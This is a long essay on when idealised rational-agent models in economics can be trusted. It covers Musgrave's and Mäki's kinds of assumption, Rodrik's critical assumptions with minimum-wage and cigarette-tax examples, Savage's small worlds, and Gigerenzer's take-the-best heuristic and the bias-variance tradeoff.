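In *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* (1981), the philosopher Alan Musgrave argued that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has too little effect on the outcome to matter. A domain assumption limits the theory to certain cases. A heuristic assumption simplifies the early stages of developing the theory. Musgrave thought Friedman's slogan, "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", was false of all three.

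Suppose an economist models the petrol stations in a town and assumes that every driver knows the price at every station. A station that charged more than the others would lose its customers, so the model predicts that all stations charge the same price. In fact, most drivers know only the two or three prices they pass on the way to work.

If the economist means the assumption as a claim about negligibility, she accepts that drivers are ignorant but holds that their ignorance barely affects prices. This could be true even if nine drivers in ten never compare stations, because the remaining tenth might be enough to keep prices competitive. If she means it as a limit on the domain, she offers the model only for places where drivers know the prices, such as towns where stations display them on roadside signs. If she means it heuristically, she has not yet claimed anything about a real town,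 because she is working out the simplest case before adding the time and fuel that drivers spend searching.

Before anyone drops an object, we can calculate the drag on it to check whether it is negligible, as Galileo's law assumes. It is harder to check in advance whether drivers' ignorance affects prices at the petrol stations, because the obvious way to find out is to look at the prices.

Deichsel and Pyka (2009), in *A Pragmatic Reading of Friedman's Methodological Essay*, use this point to defend Friedman. They note that he too wanted assumptions to be good enough approximations for the purpose, and they argue that a false claim that some factor is negligible will soon produce false predictions. But someone who has to decide whether to trust a model before its predictions can be tested still benefits from knowing which claim it depends on.

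### How an assumption can change its meaning

Suppose the economist claims that drivers' ignorance is negligible, and a survey then finds that stations a mile apart differ in price by 12 cents a litre. She could give up the claim, or she could reply that the model was only ever for markets in which buyers know the prices. The words "drivers are fully informed" and the equations stay the same, but the model no longer covers the town she built it for. If buyers later turn out to be badly informed almost everywhere, she can retreat again and describe the assumption as a first step towards a better model. Musgrave conjectured that criticism can change what an assumption means in this way, and that nobody will notice unless they keep the three meanings apart.

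Users of a model can reasonably narrow its domain when it fails, as users of Galileo's law do when they exclude feathers. The narrower claim is useful if it identifies in advance the cases where the model should apply. Restricting a model to towns with roadside price signs does this, and the next such town could show that the claim is false. If the model is instead restricted to markets where buyers know enough for it to work, the claim is true by definition and does not help anyone decide whether to use the model.

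The philosopher Uskali Mäki (2000), in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, accepted most of Musgrave's argument but refined his categories. Mäki distinguished an effect too small to detect from one too small to matter, since economists can often detect effects they can safely ignore. He also separated the description of a domain from the claim that a model applies to it. He denied that Musgrave's defence works for heuristic assumptions, which Mäki called early-step assumptions.

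Mäki gives his reasons most clearly in a later paper, *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, which discusses the assumption that an economy has no foreign trade. This is false of nearly every country. But it may still be true that foreign trade has a negligible effect on inflation, to the accuracy that central bankers expect. This claim is more likely to be true of the United States than of Finland, and more likely to be true of either country if the bankers will accept a rougher forecast. Its truth therefore depends partly on the economy and partly on what the model is used for.

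An economist might instead defend the assumption because it helps students, makes the equations easier to solve or is necessary for getting a paper into a certain journal. Each of these could be true even of a country that lives by its exports. These facts about teaching and research explain why someone made the assumption, but give no reason to expect the model to predict well. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, calls the claim that a simplification makes a problem soluble, or easier to solve, a "tractability assumption". An economist who leaves out drivers' searching because it is hard to model still needs to estimate how the omission affects her predicted prices. Mäki observes that economists seldom state or test where their models apply, and rely heavily on unspoken judgement.

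### Critical assumptions

In his book *Economics Rules* (2015), the economist Dani Rodrik proposed a way to make this judgement more explicit. He thinks economists should keep many models of the same thing and pick one for each use. Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni (2018), in *Modeling model selection in model pluralism*, divide his procedure into three steps: listing the candidate models, finding the critical assumptions of each, and checking those assumptions against the case. An assumption is critical if replacing it with a more realistic one would substantially change the model's conclusion.

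The effect of a minimum wage on jobs shows how much one critical assumption can matter. In a hypothetical town, the Lth worker adds 20 − 0.1L dollars an hour to employers' revenue, so the 50th worker adds $15 and the 75th adds $12.50. To attract L workers, employers must offer an hourly wage of 5 + 0.1L dollars, so $10 attracts 50 people and $12.50 attracts 75.

Suppose many small employers compete for these workers. None can affect the going wage, so each keeps hiring as long as another worker adds more than that wage. The wage settles at $12.50, where 75 people want work and employers want 75 workers. If the government sets a minimum wage of $14, employers keep only the workers who add at least $14, and the number of jobs falls to 60.

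Now suppose that a single employer does all the hiring and must pay everyone the same wage. It employs 50 people at $10 an hour. To attract a 51st, it would have to offer $10.10 and raise the other 50 workers' pay by 10 cents each. The extra worker would cost $15.10 an hour and add only $14.90, so the employer stops at 50. With a minimum wage of $14, it must pay the first 50 workers $14 whether or not it hires another. The 51st now costs $14 and still adds $14.90, so the employer keeps hiring until it has 60 workers. The minimum wage therefore adds ten jobs in this case, although it eliminated 15 under competition.

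| Minimum wage | Jobs with many employers | Jobs with a single employer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 50 |
| $12 | 75 | 70 |
| $14 | 60 | 60 |
| $16 | 40 | 40 |

A single employer will also cut jobs if the minimum wage is high enough, which in this town means above $15. Below $15, the direction of the effect depends on whether an employer can hire more people without raising the wage. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare extend the term to any market where a buyer has some influence over the price, so a town with several employers may still behave more like the right-hand column.

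In Rodrik's example of a tax on cigarettes, the size of the price rise depends on how many firms there are and how they set prices. Suppose that a packet costs $4 to make, that demand falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a price of $10, and that each of n identical firms chooses the output that maximises its profit, given what the others produce. The price is then (10 + 4n)/(n + 1) dollars. A tax of $1 a packet raises it by n/(n + 1) dollars, which is 50 cents for one firm, 80 cents for four and almost $1 for a great many. If the firms add 25 per cent to their costs instead of maximising profit, the price rises by $1.25.

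The price rises in every case, so an official who only wants to know whether the tax will make cigarettes more expensive can ignore the number of firms and how rational they are, at least within these limits. But the increase ranges from 50 cents to $1.25, so an official who needs to know its size can't ignore them. Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni point out that the critical assumptions also change if the question is about price controls on cigarettes. The availability of substitutes then matters because it affects how competitive the industry is.

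### Four ways of checking

Rodrik suggests four ways to check a model against a case, and economists can combine them. The most direct is to check the critical assumptions. According to a Cato Institute review of his book, he would do this for an oil market by looking at the number of producers, each one's market share and how easily new ones could enter. For the minimum wage, an economist would look at the same things for employers within commuting distance.

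One can also check whether the mechanism in the model is operating. A single employer holds back from hiring because raising one worker's wage means raising everyone's. It would take on more people at the present wage, so it should have vacancies it cannot fill. The review's own example is weaker. Rodrik confirms that a fall in the supply of oil raises its price, which is intuitive and has happened many times. But both the competitive and the monopoly model include this mechanism, so confirming it does not help anyone choose between them.

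Friedman's test is to check the direct implications by seeing whether jobs rose or fell after an increase in the minimum wage. This requires an increase that has already happened somewhere similar, and Rodrik warns that results from one place may not hold elsewhere. For example, cameras in classrooms got some teachers in India to turn up for work, but might not have the same effect in other places.

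The remaining method is to test a model's incidental implications, which are the ones nobody built it to explain. Countries that trade more tend to have larger public sectors, and one model explains this by treating public spending as insurance against shocks from abroad. Because economists designed the model to fit that pattern, the pattern is poor evidence for it. But the model also implies that public spending should depend on how much the economy fluctuates, rather than on trade as such, and economists can check this against other data. The Cato Institute's review suggests similar tests for the minimum wage. If the competitive model is right, workers who keep their jobs might lose benefits other than pay, and goods that take a lot of low-paid labour to produce might become more expensive.

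### Can the procedure pick one model?

Rodrik calls choosing a model a craft. Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni wanted to see how much of this craft they could turn into a mechanical procedure. They asked what would make the procedure decidable, meaning that it always determines whether to select a model for a given purpose, and so leaves one model for each purpose.

They describe a model as a list of assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ together with a theoretical base and rules for drawing conclusions. In game theory, for instance, the base includes the principle that players maximise expected utility. They represent the user's purpose by a set R, which pairs the inputs she may want to try with the outputs she wants to know. For the minimum wage, the inputs could be "no minimum" and "$14", and the output could be the number of jobs. In simplified notation, let f(i, Aₖ) be the output of the model for input i,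 and let Âₖ be a more realistic replacement for Aₖ. The assumption Aₖ is critical for R if

f(i, Aₖ) ≠ f(i, Âₖ) for at least one input i in R.

Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni had to fill five gaps to complete the procedure. Rodrik had asked for candidate models to be plausible, reasonable and intuitive, without defining these words. Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni require plausible assumptions, reasonable rules of derivation and an intuitive theoretical base, and they exclude models that assume their own conclusions. This clarifies what each word applies to, though somebody still has to decide what is plausible.

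They also had to specify the purpose before looking for critical assumptions. Every assumption makes a difference to some conclusion, even if that conclusion is only the assumption itself, so "critical" means nothing until the user has chosen a question. The set R has to record whether she wants to know the direction of an effect or its size, which is the difference between the two officials in the cigarette example.

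Another gap is that some assumptions have no more realistic version. A model may treat time as continuous or as a series of steps, and neither choice describes a market better. If the result depends on the choice, it may come from the mathematics rather than the market. The remedy is robustness analysis, in which the economist replaces one convenient assumption with another and checks whether the conclusion still holds. If it does, her confidence should increase only if the alternatives do not share the same error.

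Rodrik treats models with the same critical assumptions as a single model, so Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni keep one model from each such group and drop the others. This can cause trouble when the purpose changes. A model with one firm and a model with ten are interchangeable for predicting whether the cigarette price will rise or fall. But an economist who kept the one-firm model, and was later asked how far the price would rise, would have to go back to her original list of models.

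The last gap is in the checking itself. Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni treat a mechanism as a chain of intermediate results between input and output, so that it can be checked. But models with the same critical assumptions can have different chains, and the procedure may already have discarded the model with the right one. A model with no intermediate steps also has an unfair advantage, because it has no steps for the evidence to contradict. Checking incidental implications is difficult too, because they concern a new question, for which other assumptions may be critical.

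Even with the gaps filled, the procedure can leave too many models. This happens if the standards for getting onto the list are too loose, or if evidence is scarce because experiments are impossible or the law restricts the data. It also happens if every assumption is crucial to the result, because robustness analysis then removes nothing, though models that fragile are doubtful anyway. The procedure may also require too many tests. Each critical assumption of each model must be tested against each piece of evidence, so ten models with three critical assumptions each and five pieces of evidence would need 150 tests. Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni suspect that a decision tree in Rodrik's book, with 24 distinctions, is already close to the practical limit. They add that a model can be the only one left and still not deserve trust. All the candidates may be poor, as both explanations of the randomly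 moving triangle were.

In *Second thoughts on economics rules*, a reply in the same symposium, Rodrik accepted most of this. He had expected the candidates to come from economists' existing library of models, and had not thought this would be controversial. He agreed that which assumptions are critical depends on the question, and that checking may have to go beyond them. He also agreed that too many models may survive, which he said was why he had stressed craft. (The philosopher Walter Veit goes further and argues that no general framework for selecting models exists.) Rodrik added that models are useful even when too many survive, because they let economists who disagree find out what they disagree about. That improves the debate, but a minister still has to choose between two surviving models that predict opposite effects on jobs.

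Rodrik's remarks on the financial crisis suggest how hard it is to choose the right model in time. He thinks that models with forward-looking households and smoothly working markets may have done well in the 1990s, became less useful as finance grew, and were largely irrelevant once the crisis struck. In his view, economists should have changed models as circumstances changed, but he does not say how much finance had to grow before they should have switched. Without a threshold, his account is hard to tell apart from restricting a model's domain after it has failed, which worried Musgrave.

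### Checking for rationality

In the minimum wage case, the assumption about market power is critical, but so is the assumption in both models that employers maximise profits. Suppose that the single employer has a fixed wage budget instead, as a hospital might. At $10 an hour, its 50 workers cost $500 an hour. At $14, the same budget pays for only 35, so the employer cuts 15 jobs where a profit-maximiser would have added ten. Counting the employers in the town would not have revealed this difference. The cigarette price moved in the same direction whether or not the firms were rational, but here the employer's rationality determines whether jobs rise or fall.

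Deichsel and Pyka doubt that anyone can check such an assumption directly. They class rationality as a heuristic assumption, which has no direct empirical implications and cannot be compared with the world on its own. They think one should judge it by whether it leads to fruitful research. Their view is persuasive for the bare claim that people maximise something, because one could describe almost any behaviour that way. The hospital's managers, for example, may be maximising the quality of care they can buy with a fixed budget.

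More specific claims are easier to check. One can ask drivers what three nearby stations charge, offer people the two Allais choices, or read the hospital's accounts to see what it did the last time wages rose. Friedman would distrust the managers' own explanations, but their past decisions are the kind of evidence he wanted.

Market power is harder to observe than Rodrik's examples suggest. A firm that can set its price will charge more than its marginal cost, and economists measure its power by this mark-up. Hindriks points out that marginal cost is not in the official statistics, so they need further assumptions to infer the mark-up. In 1957 Robert Solow devised a measure of productivity growth that assumed perfect competition, so that price could stand in for marginal cost. In the 1980s Robert Hall dropped that assumption in order to estimate the mark-up, but had to assume instead that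 productivity grew at a constant rate apart from random shocks. Werner Roeger (1995) avoided this by combining two measures of productivity, so that its growth dropped out of the equation. Hall and Roeger both still assumed that the mark-up was constant and that doubling all inputs would double output. Hall doubted the assumption about inputs because he found high mark-ups in industries with low profits. To measure an employer's power, one would compare the wage with the value of what an extra worker produces, but that value is also unobservable, so Solow had to assume competition for labour as well.

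Checking market power and checking rationality therefore both involve inference. For market power, economists infer a single quantity, the mark-up, which they can estimate in several ways and compare across industries, but they have no such quantity for rationality. Someone checking an employer's rationality has to decide which departure from the model to look for, and a fixed budget, a habit of copying rivals and an over-optimistic sales forecast would each affect the number of jobs differently.

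## The view that the environment decides

An economist can find out a good deal about the decision an employer faces, even if she can't measure how rational the employer is. She can count the options and estimate how much a mistake would cost and how soon it would be discovered. Some statisticians, economists and psychologists think that features like these indicate which model of choice will hold. If they are right, economists could state a model's domain before using it, instead of narrowing it after each failure, as Musgrave feared they would.

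### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to choices where nobody knows the true probabilities, such as bets on a horse race, but he thought the theory had a limited range of use. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) introduces his way of describing decisions with the example of a man making an omelette. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. He can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check, or throw it away. With two possible states of the egg and three acts, he has six consequences to consider. For example, if he uses the saucer and the egg is good, he gets a six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash.

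A problem like this, in which the chooser can list all the relevant states and consequences beforehand, is a small world. If the man is also unsure whether one bad egg would spoil the omelette, he has four states to consider instead of two. Adding uncertainties like this soon makes the list too long for anyone to use. Suppose someone planning a picnic faces ten yes-or-no uncertainties, such as whether it will rain and whether the guests will bring their children. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. If she could respond to each state in either of two ways, she would have 2¹⁰²⁴ plans to compare, a number with 309 digits.

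Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life this way, and thought that even planning a picnic or a game of chess this way was far beyond human ability. He contrasted planning for everything now ("Look before you leap") with waiting to decide ("You can cross that bridge when you come to it"). His compromise was to plan for everything only within a world small enough to make that practical. He could not give criteria for choosing such a world, and suspected that the choice might depend on judgement and experience, though he thought people largely agreed about it in practice.

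A choice between a few options can still involve a large world. Savage's example is Jones, who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. Each apparently certain result is really a gamble with further results of its own. The convertible is worth having only if Jones gets the long holiday in the sun that he hopes for, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill. An economist who models the choice as a small world therefore assumes that these later gambles do not change which option is best, and she cannot tell from the list of three options whether that assumption is right.

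Savage was mainly interested in how to make one's decisions consistent, rather than in predicting what people do. The economist Ken Binmore applies the limit to both. In *Rational Decisions*, he holds that the theory is unsuitable for the large worlds of scientific discovery and macroeconomics. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), he compares economists who use it everywhere to people who do geometry as though the Earth were flat. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to almost exactly 180 degrees, but the total is noticeably higher for a very large triangle on the Earth's surface.

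A surveyor can calculate beforehand how far the angles of a triangle on the Earth's surface will add up to more than 180 degrees, because the excess is proportional to the triangle's area. For a triangle as big as France, it is about three quarters of a degree. No one has a similar formula for the small-world limit that predicts how far people's choices will depart from the theory as the list of states gets longer.

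Binmore does give a reason why even a sensible person may break the theory's rules in a large world. He imagines a woman, Alice, who asks herself what she would believe after each possible course of events, and adjusts her answers until they are consistent. After that, updating her beliefs by Bayes' rule only means applying the answers she has already settled on. But if something happens that she had not considered, as in the credit crunch of 2007–2008, she would be foolish not to think again, and her new beliefs may not follow from her old ones.

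It is less clear that people follow the rules in small worlds. In Daniel Ellsberg's proposed experiment, an urn contains 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which according to the theory means they think red is more likely. Yet they would also rather bet on "black or white" than on "red or white", which means they think black is more likely. No probabilities fit both preferences, although Binmore admits that the urn seems about as small as a world can get.

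His reply is that many of these experiments make the world larger than it looks, because someone who suspects the experimenter of controlling the draw has more to think about than coloured balls. When Binmore and two colleagues took care to minimise this possibility, they found very little of the usual dislike of unknown probabilities. Another researcher found that just asking people whether they trust the experimenter makes the dislike stronger. The reply is good because an experimenter can check for suspicion without first looking at the bets.

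But Binmore adds that the theory does reasonably well only if researchers also exclude people who fail some test of rationality. Whether this makes the theory's success informative depends on the test. If researchers exclude everyone who bets inconsistently on the urn, the theory is bound to succeed with the rest. But the theory could still fail if they instead exclude people who change their answers to a different question when it is reworded, so success would then be some evidence for it. Binmore accepts that the two restrictions together leave out a lot, since most worlds of interest are large and most people are irrational much of the time.

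### Simplicity, incentives and practice

In *Why experiment in economics?*, Binmore (1999) proposed three conditions for expecting economic theory to work. The problem should be simple, the incentives should be adequate, and people should have enough time to learn by trial and error. A café owner setting the price of coffee comes close to meeting all three. She has one number to choose, her income depends on it, and she can change it next week if sales fall. Someone choosing a pension has a much stronger incentive to get it right, but the problem is complicated and he may not learn that he chose badly until he is 65.

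In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis to explain why practice might matter. It holds that people have consistent preferences but do not fully know them at first. Their early choices in an unfamiliar setting are impulsive and may look irrational. As they choose repeatedly, with real rewards and a chance to see the results, they find out what they want, and their choices come closer to what the rational model predicts. Someone new to wine may buy her first bottles by the label, but after a year she buys the ones she likes. On this view, people may answer Allais's questions inconsistently because they have not yet had any practice with such gambles.

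An alternative is that practice creates preferences instead of revealing them. The wine drinker may like Rioja because her local shop stocked it. Her choices would settle down either way, so their settling is weak evidence for Plott's view. If people who started with different shops came to like the same wines, that would be better evidence.

Experimenters have varied the stakes, the difficulty of the task and the amount of practice, with mixed results. Binmore's conditions are hard to test as they stand because they do not specify how simple the task must be, how large the incentives must be or how long people must have to learn. When the theory fails, its defender can therefore always reply that the incentives were too small.

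In *Method in Experiment* (2002), Vernon Smith, one of the founders of experimental economics, defends that kind of reply. He points out that every test of a theory also depends on side assumptions, such as that the payoffs were adequate, the instructions were clear and the right people took part. When a prediction fails, experimenters look for a flaw in the test and run more experiments. Smith thinks this is better practice than declaring the theory false, because it gradually reduces experimental error. He is right if the experimenter goes on to raise the payoffs and reports whether the prediction then succeeds, since blaming the payoffs alone doesn't show when the theory can be trusted. Over time, such experiments could show how large the payoffs need to be for a given kind of task.

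### Rules that fit their surroundings

Savage and Binmore ask when the rational model applies, and a group of psychologists have asked what people should use where it doesn't. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts designing a tin can with designing an aircraft's flight control system. A can manufacturer could safely claim that no other design uses less tin, but aircraft operate in conditions so complex and uncertain that there may be no best design for the control system.

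Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued from the 1950s that people in such situations look for an option that is good enough. He compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the chooser's mental capacities, because neither explains behaviour alone. Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and others developed this into the idea of ecological rationality, which judges a way of deciding by how well it does in a particular environment. They focus especially on heuristics, simple decision rules that ignore some of the available information.

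Their best-known example is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* as a rule for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure. The chooser checks yes-or-no clues, called cues, from most to least reliable. She stops at the first cue on which the two things differ and picks the one it favours. A cue's reliability, called its validity, is R/(R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers it gives in past cases where the two things differed on it.

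*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the rule with homelessness in American cities. In the table, 1 means that the cue points to more homelessness, and the cues are listed from most to least valid.

| Cue | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
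| Warm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeless per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

The chooser needs only the first row to compare Los Angeles with Chicago, and the first two rows to compare Chicago with New Orleans. She gets five of the six possible pairs right and looks at an average of two cues per pair. Her one mistake is to put New York above Chicago. Counting the 1s for each city would give the same ranking and the same mistake, but she would have to look at every cue each time.

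Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a larger test with 50 cities. The researchers used a random half of the cities to work out the order of the cues, and the other half to test how well each method predicted. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights the cues to best fit the data, did best on the first half, but take-the-best did better on the second. The same was true on average across 20 problems, including house prices, professors' salaries and rainfall, even though take-the-best used fewer than a third of the cues.

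Whether take-the-best predicts better depends on the method it is compared with. On the same 20 problems, a more elaborate statistical model that took days to compute predicted slightly better than take-the-best, by up to three percentage points on average. A much simpler model that treats the cues as independent also did slightly better. The tests therefore show that someone who ignores most of the information can predict almost as well as a method that uses all of it, and sometimes better.

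### How ignoring information can help

It seems impossible that a method could do better by using less information. The explanation is that predictions go wrong in more than one way. Statisticians write the expected squared error of a prediction as

noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the part of prediction error that no method can remove. Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction across many different samples. Variance is how much those predictions differ from sample to sample. Ignoring information usually increases bias but reduces variance.

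Suppose a petrol company wants to know how much petrol the average driver in one town buys each week. The true average is 42 litres there and 38 in the next town, with a standard deviation of 10 litres among drivers in each town. The company doesn't know these figures, but it has asked n drivers in each town how much they buy. If it averages only the drivers in the first town, its estimate is unbiased and has a variance of 100/n. If it averages all 2n drivers, the variance falls to 50/n, but the estimate is centred on 40 instead of 42, so the squared bias is 4.

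| Drivers asked in each town | Error using one town | Error using both towns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 14 |
| 12 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| 50 | 2 | 5 |

With up to 12 drivers in each town, the company does better to ignore where they live. With more, it should keep the towns apart. In general, if each town differs from the midpoint by d and individual drivers have a standard deviation of σ, ignoring the town is better when

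n < σ²/(2d²).

Like the boundary of Galileo's law, this one comes from a calculation and shows which quantities matter. To use it, the company would need to know d, the difference it lacks the data to measure, though a rough idea may be enough. With five drivers in each town, pooling is better as long as the two towns' true averages differ by less than about 6 litres a week, and the company may know the area well enough to be fairly confident that they do.

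Take-the-best gains in the same way. Multiple regression has to estimate a weight for every cue while allowing for how the cues are related, and these estimates vary a lot when there are few data, whereas take-the-best needs only an order for the cues. Gigerenzer and colleagues report a test on the populations of 83 German cities in which a computer tried every possible order of nine cues and found the one that worked best on half of the cities. On the other half, this order predicted less well than ranking the cues by validity, because it had partly fitted chance patterns in the first half. *Learning From Small Samples* adds that people or machines can make substantial progress in learning such rules from only a few examples.

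### When the best cue is enough

For yes-or-no cues, there is an exact condition under which deciding by the best cue alone always gives the same answer as adding up all the cues by weight. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that this happens if each weight is larger than the sum of all those after it:

wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₖ.

This is because the heaviest cue on which the options differ adds wᵢ to one option's total. Even if all the lighter cues favour the other option, they add only the sum on the right, which is smaller than wᵢ, so that option's total stays lower.

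Weights of 4, 2 and 1 meet the condition, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 do not, because 4 is less than 3 + 2. If one option has only the first cue, (1, 0, 0), and another has only the other two, (0, 1, 1), the best cue favours the first option, but the weighted sum favours the second by 5 to 4. The condition also depends on the cues being yes-or-no. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, an option that is ahead by a tenth of a unit on the first cue and behind by a whole unit on the second loses the weighted sum by 2 to 0.4.

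Gigerenzer and colleagues found weights that met the condition in four of their 20 problems. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, fitted weighted sums to many parts of each of 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, sport and business. When Şimşek turned all the cues into yes-or-no form, an average of 17 per cent of the fitted sums had weights that met the condition. In 32 of the datasets, fewer than 1 per cent did.

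So the condition seldom holds, but the best cue and the weighted sum nearly always agree anyway. The weights 4, 3 and 2 suggest why. Three yes-or-no cues allow eight options and therefore 28 pairs, and the two methods disagree on only one of them, the pair above. Şimşek counted how often such agreement occurs in real data, and how often one can predict it without knowing the exact weights.

| Average share of pairs | Yes-or-no cues | Original cues |
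|---|---|---|
| One option is at least as good on every cue | 51% | 25% |
| One option is at least as good on every running total | 87% | 58% |
| The best cue agrees with the weighted sum | 93% | 83% |

Two piles of coins illustrate the second row. The first has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins. The second has 3, 5 and 1. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, but the first is ahead on every running total of coins, counted from the most valuable kind down (6 against 3, 10 against 8, and 12 against 9). Anyone who knows how the coins rank in value can therefore tell that the first pile is worth more, without knowing the exact value of any coin.

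If one flat is cheaper, larger and nearer to work than another, a buyer who weighs everything carefully and a buyer who looks only at the price will choose the same flat. The idealised model will predict both choices correctly. An economist can see this in advance by comparing the flats on those three features, without finding out how either buyer thinks.

This may happen less often than these results suggest. In one of the datasets with its original cues, the best cue and the weighted sum agreed only 49 per cent of the time. Şimşek also took the order of the cues from the weighted sum, and notes that a person's own order may be different. The datasets include every possible pair, whereas a real buyer usually chooses from a shortlist. Few buyers will keep a flat on their list if it is worse than another on every cue, and a flat that is worse in every other way will normally be cheaper, which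 makes it better on one cue. Difficult pairs are therefore probably more common among the choices people actually think about than in the datasets.

### Do people use the rule that fits?

A rule can suit an environment without anybody using it there. To show that people use it, researchers need to identify the rule that produced their choices, which is difficult because different rules often lead to the same choice. Most choices that fit take-the-best also fit a weighted sum. Researchers can distinguish the two only with pairs like (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), where the rules can lead to different choices.

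Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto tested whether people adapt their way of choosing to the environment, in an experiment that Gigerenzer and colleagues describe. Participants played bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy, using six cues such as profitability. They got no feedback on the first 24 pairs but learned the correct answer after each later pair. For one group, take-the-best gave the correct answer in about 90 per cent of cases, while for the other a weighted sum did. Choices that fitted take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second. The task was otherwise the same, so the environment changed how people chose.

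*Fast and effective* reports less support for simple rules. Its 26 participants each made 600 choices between two job candidates, who differed on three to five qualities, and had about a second and a half for each choice. The researchers classified 59 per cent of them as using a weighted sum and 29 per cent as using take-the-best. Overall, the participants chose correctly about 86 per cent of the time. The experimenters told them how important each quality was, so they did not have to estimate the weights from a few examples, and take-the-best lost its main advantage. Still, the experiment shows that one cannot infer from time pressure alone that people will ignore information, and that different people can use different rules in the same environment, which a list of the environment's features would not predict.

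### Choosing how to choose

No single rule works well everywhere, so people who have several rules need a way to pick one. Katsikopoulos and Martignon (2006), in *Naïve heuristics for paired comparisons*, found that when cues depend on one another, take-the-best tends to be more accurate than counting the cues in each option's favour, but counting is sometimes better. To apply the condition on weights, the chooser would have to know the weights, and she could then simply use them to add up the cues. A reviewer of Şimşek's paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS asked whether the paper's description of some choices as easier includes the effort of deciding when to use the simple rule.

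Assuming that people calculate which rule has the highest expected value, after allowing for the effort, would bring back the idealised agent, with an even harder problem to solve. She would also have to decide how much effort to put into choosing a rule, how much to put into that decision, and so on without end.

Defenders of heuristics answer that people can learn which rule to use without calculating. In Rieskamp and Otto's theory, a person starts with some tendency to use each rule, and a rule that works well becomes more likely to be used again. This avoids the endless series of calculations, and it fits what happened to the bank consultants. Another answer is that choosing the wrong rule often does little harm, because the rules so often lead to the same choice.

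Learning of this kind needs feedback, so it depends on Binmore's third condition. The café owner can learn that a simple pricing rule works for her, but the person with a pension cannot learn in time. The structure of his problem may therefore show which rule would serve him best, but not which one he will use. Gigerenzer's account of the environment and Binmore's account of trial and error therefore apply to many of the same cases. In those cases people have had the chance to adjust, and they may do well by following the rational model or by using a short cut that gives much the same result.

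An economist or psychologist who models people still has to choose a rule to describe what they do. *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) defends a gradual way of doing this. The researcher works out the best behaviour for the person's goals and environment, and compares it with what the person does. Any systematic difference is evidence of a limit the model left out, such as the effort that thinking takes. The researcher adds this limit to the model, works out the best behaviour again and looks for the next difference. Fleig-Goldstein compares this to research on gravity after Newton, where each gap between theory and observation helped astronomers find something they had missed.

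The comparison makes the idealised model useful even where it predicts badly, but the gap between prediction and behaviour does not show its own cause. Astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury and never found the planet, because the fault was in Newton's theory. A psychologist who attributes a gap to the effort of thinking may likewise be wrong, and people may not be choosing as well as their limits allow. She can find out by testing the revised model on a new task. Until somebody has done that for the kind of choice in question, a description of the environment will not show how large the model's error is.

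## The view that the choice of model is a matter of judgement

Friedman, Savage and Rodrik disagree about a good deal, but all three rely on judgement for the last step in applying a model. Some philosophers and economists think research will never replace this judgement with a hard rule for applying idealised agent models. Such a rule would determine, from facts known beforehand, whether the error will be small enough, as gt/v_t < √(6e) does for a falling body.

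Four separate arguments support this view, and some are much stronger than others.

### No wider theory

Physicists can calculate the error in Galileo's law from a wider theory, but no accepted theory of behaviour does the same for the idealised agent. Even rank-dependent utility has weights that economists cannot measure before people choose.

This argument rules out only one way of getting a rule. Reynolds found by experiment where smooth flow breaks down, and psychologists might find similar boundaries for choice. Some boundaries need no theory of behaviour. The petrol company, for example, could use statistics alone to work out when it can ignore the town a driver lives in. We lack a wider theory today, but someone may still develop one.

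AI safety researchers have argued about that last point for years on the forum LessWrong, under the name "realism about rationality". Realists think that rational agency is like momentum, which physicists can define exactly and prove things about. Sceptics think it is more like biological fitness, which biologists need as a concept but can't reduce to a simple formula, because an animal's fitness depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. If the realists are right, a theory of agency might one day supply the missing error term.

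One reply to the sceptics is that fitness is more exact than they suggest. Biologists have used it to show that natural selection favours helping a relative when

rb > c,

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and c is the number the helper loses. For full siblings r is one half, so help that costs one offspring must bring the sibling more than two. But b and c are hard to measure in the wild. A similar inequality for human choice would be a great advance, and economists would still have to find a way to measure its terms before the choice.

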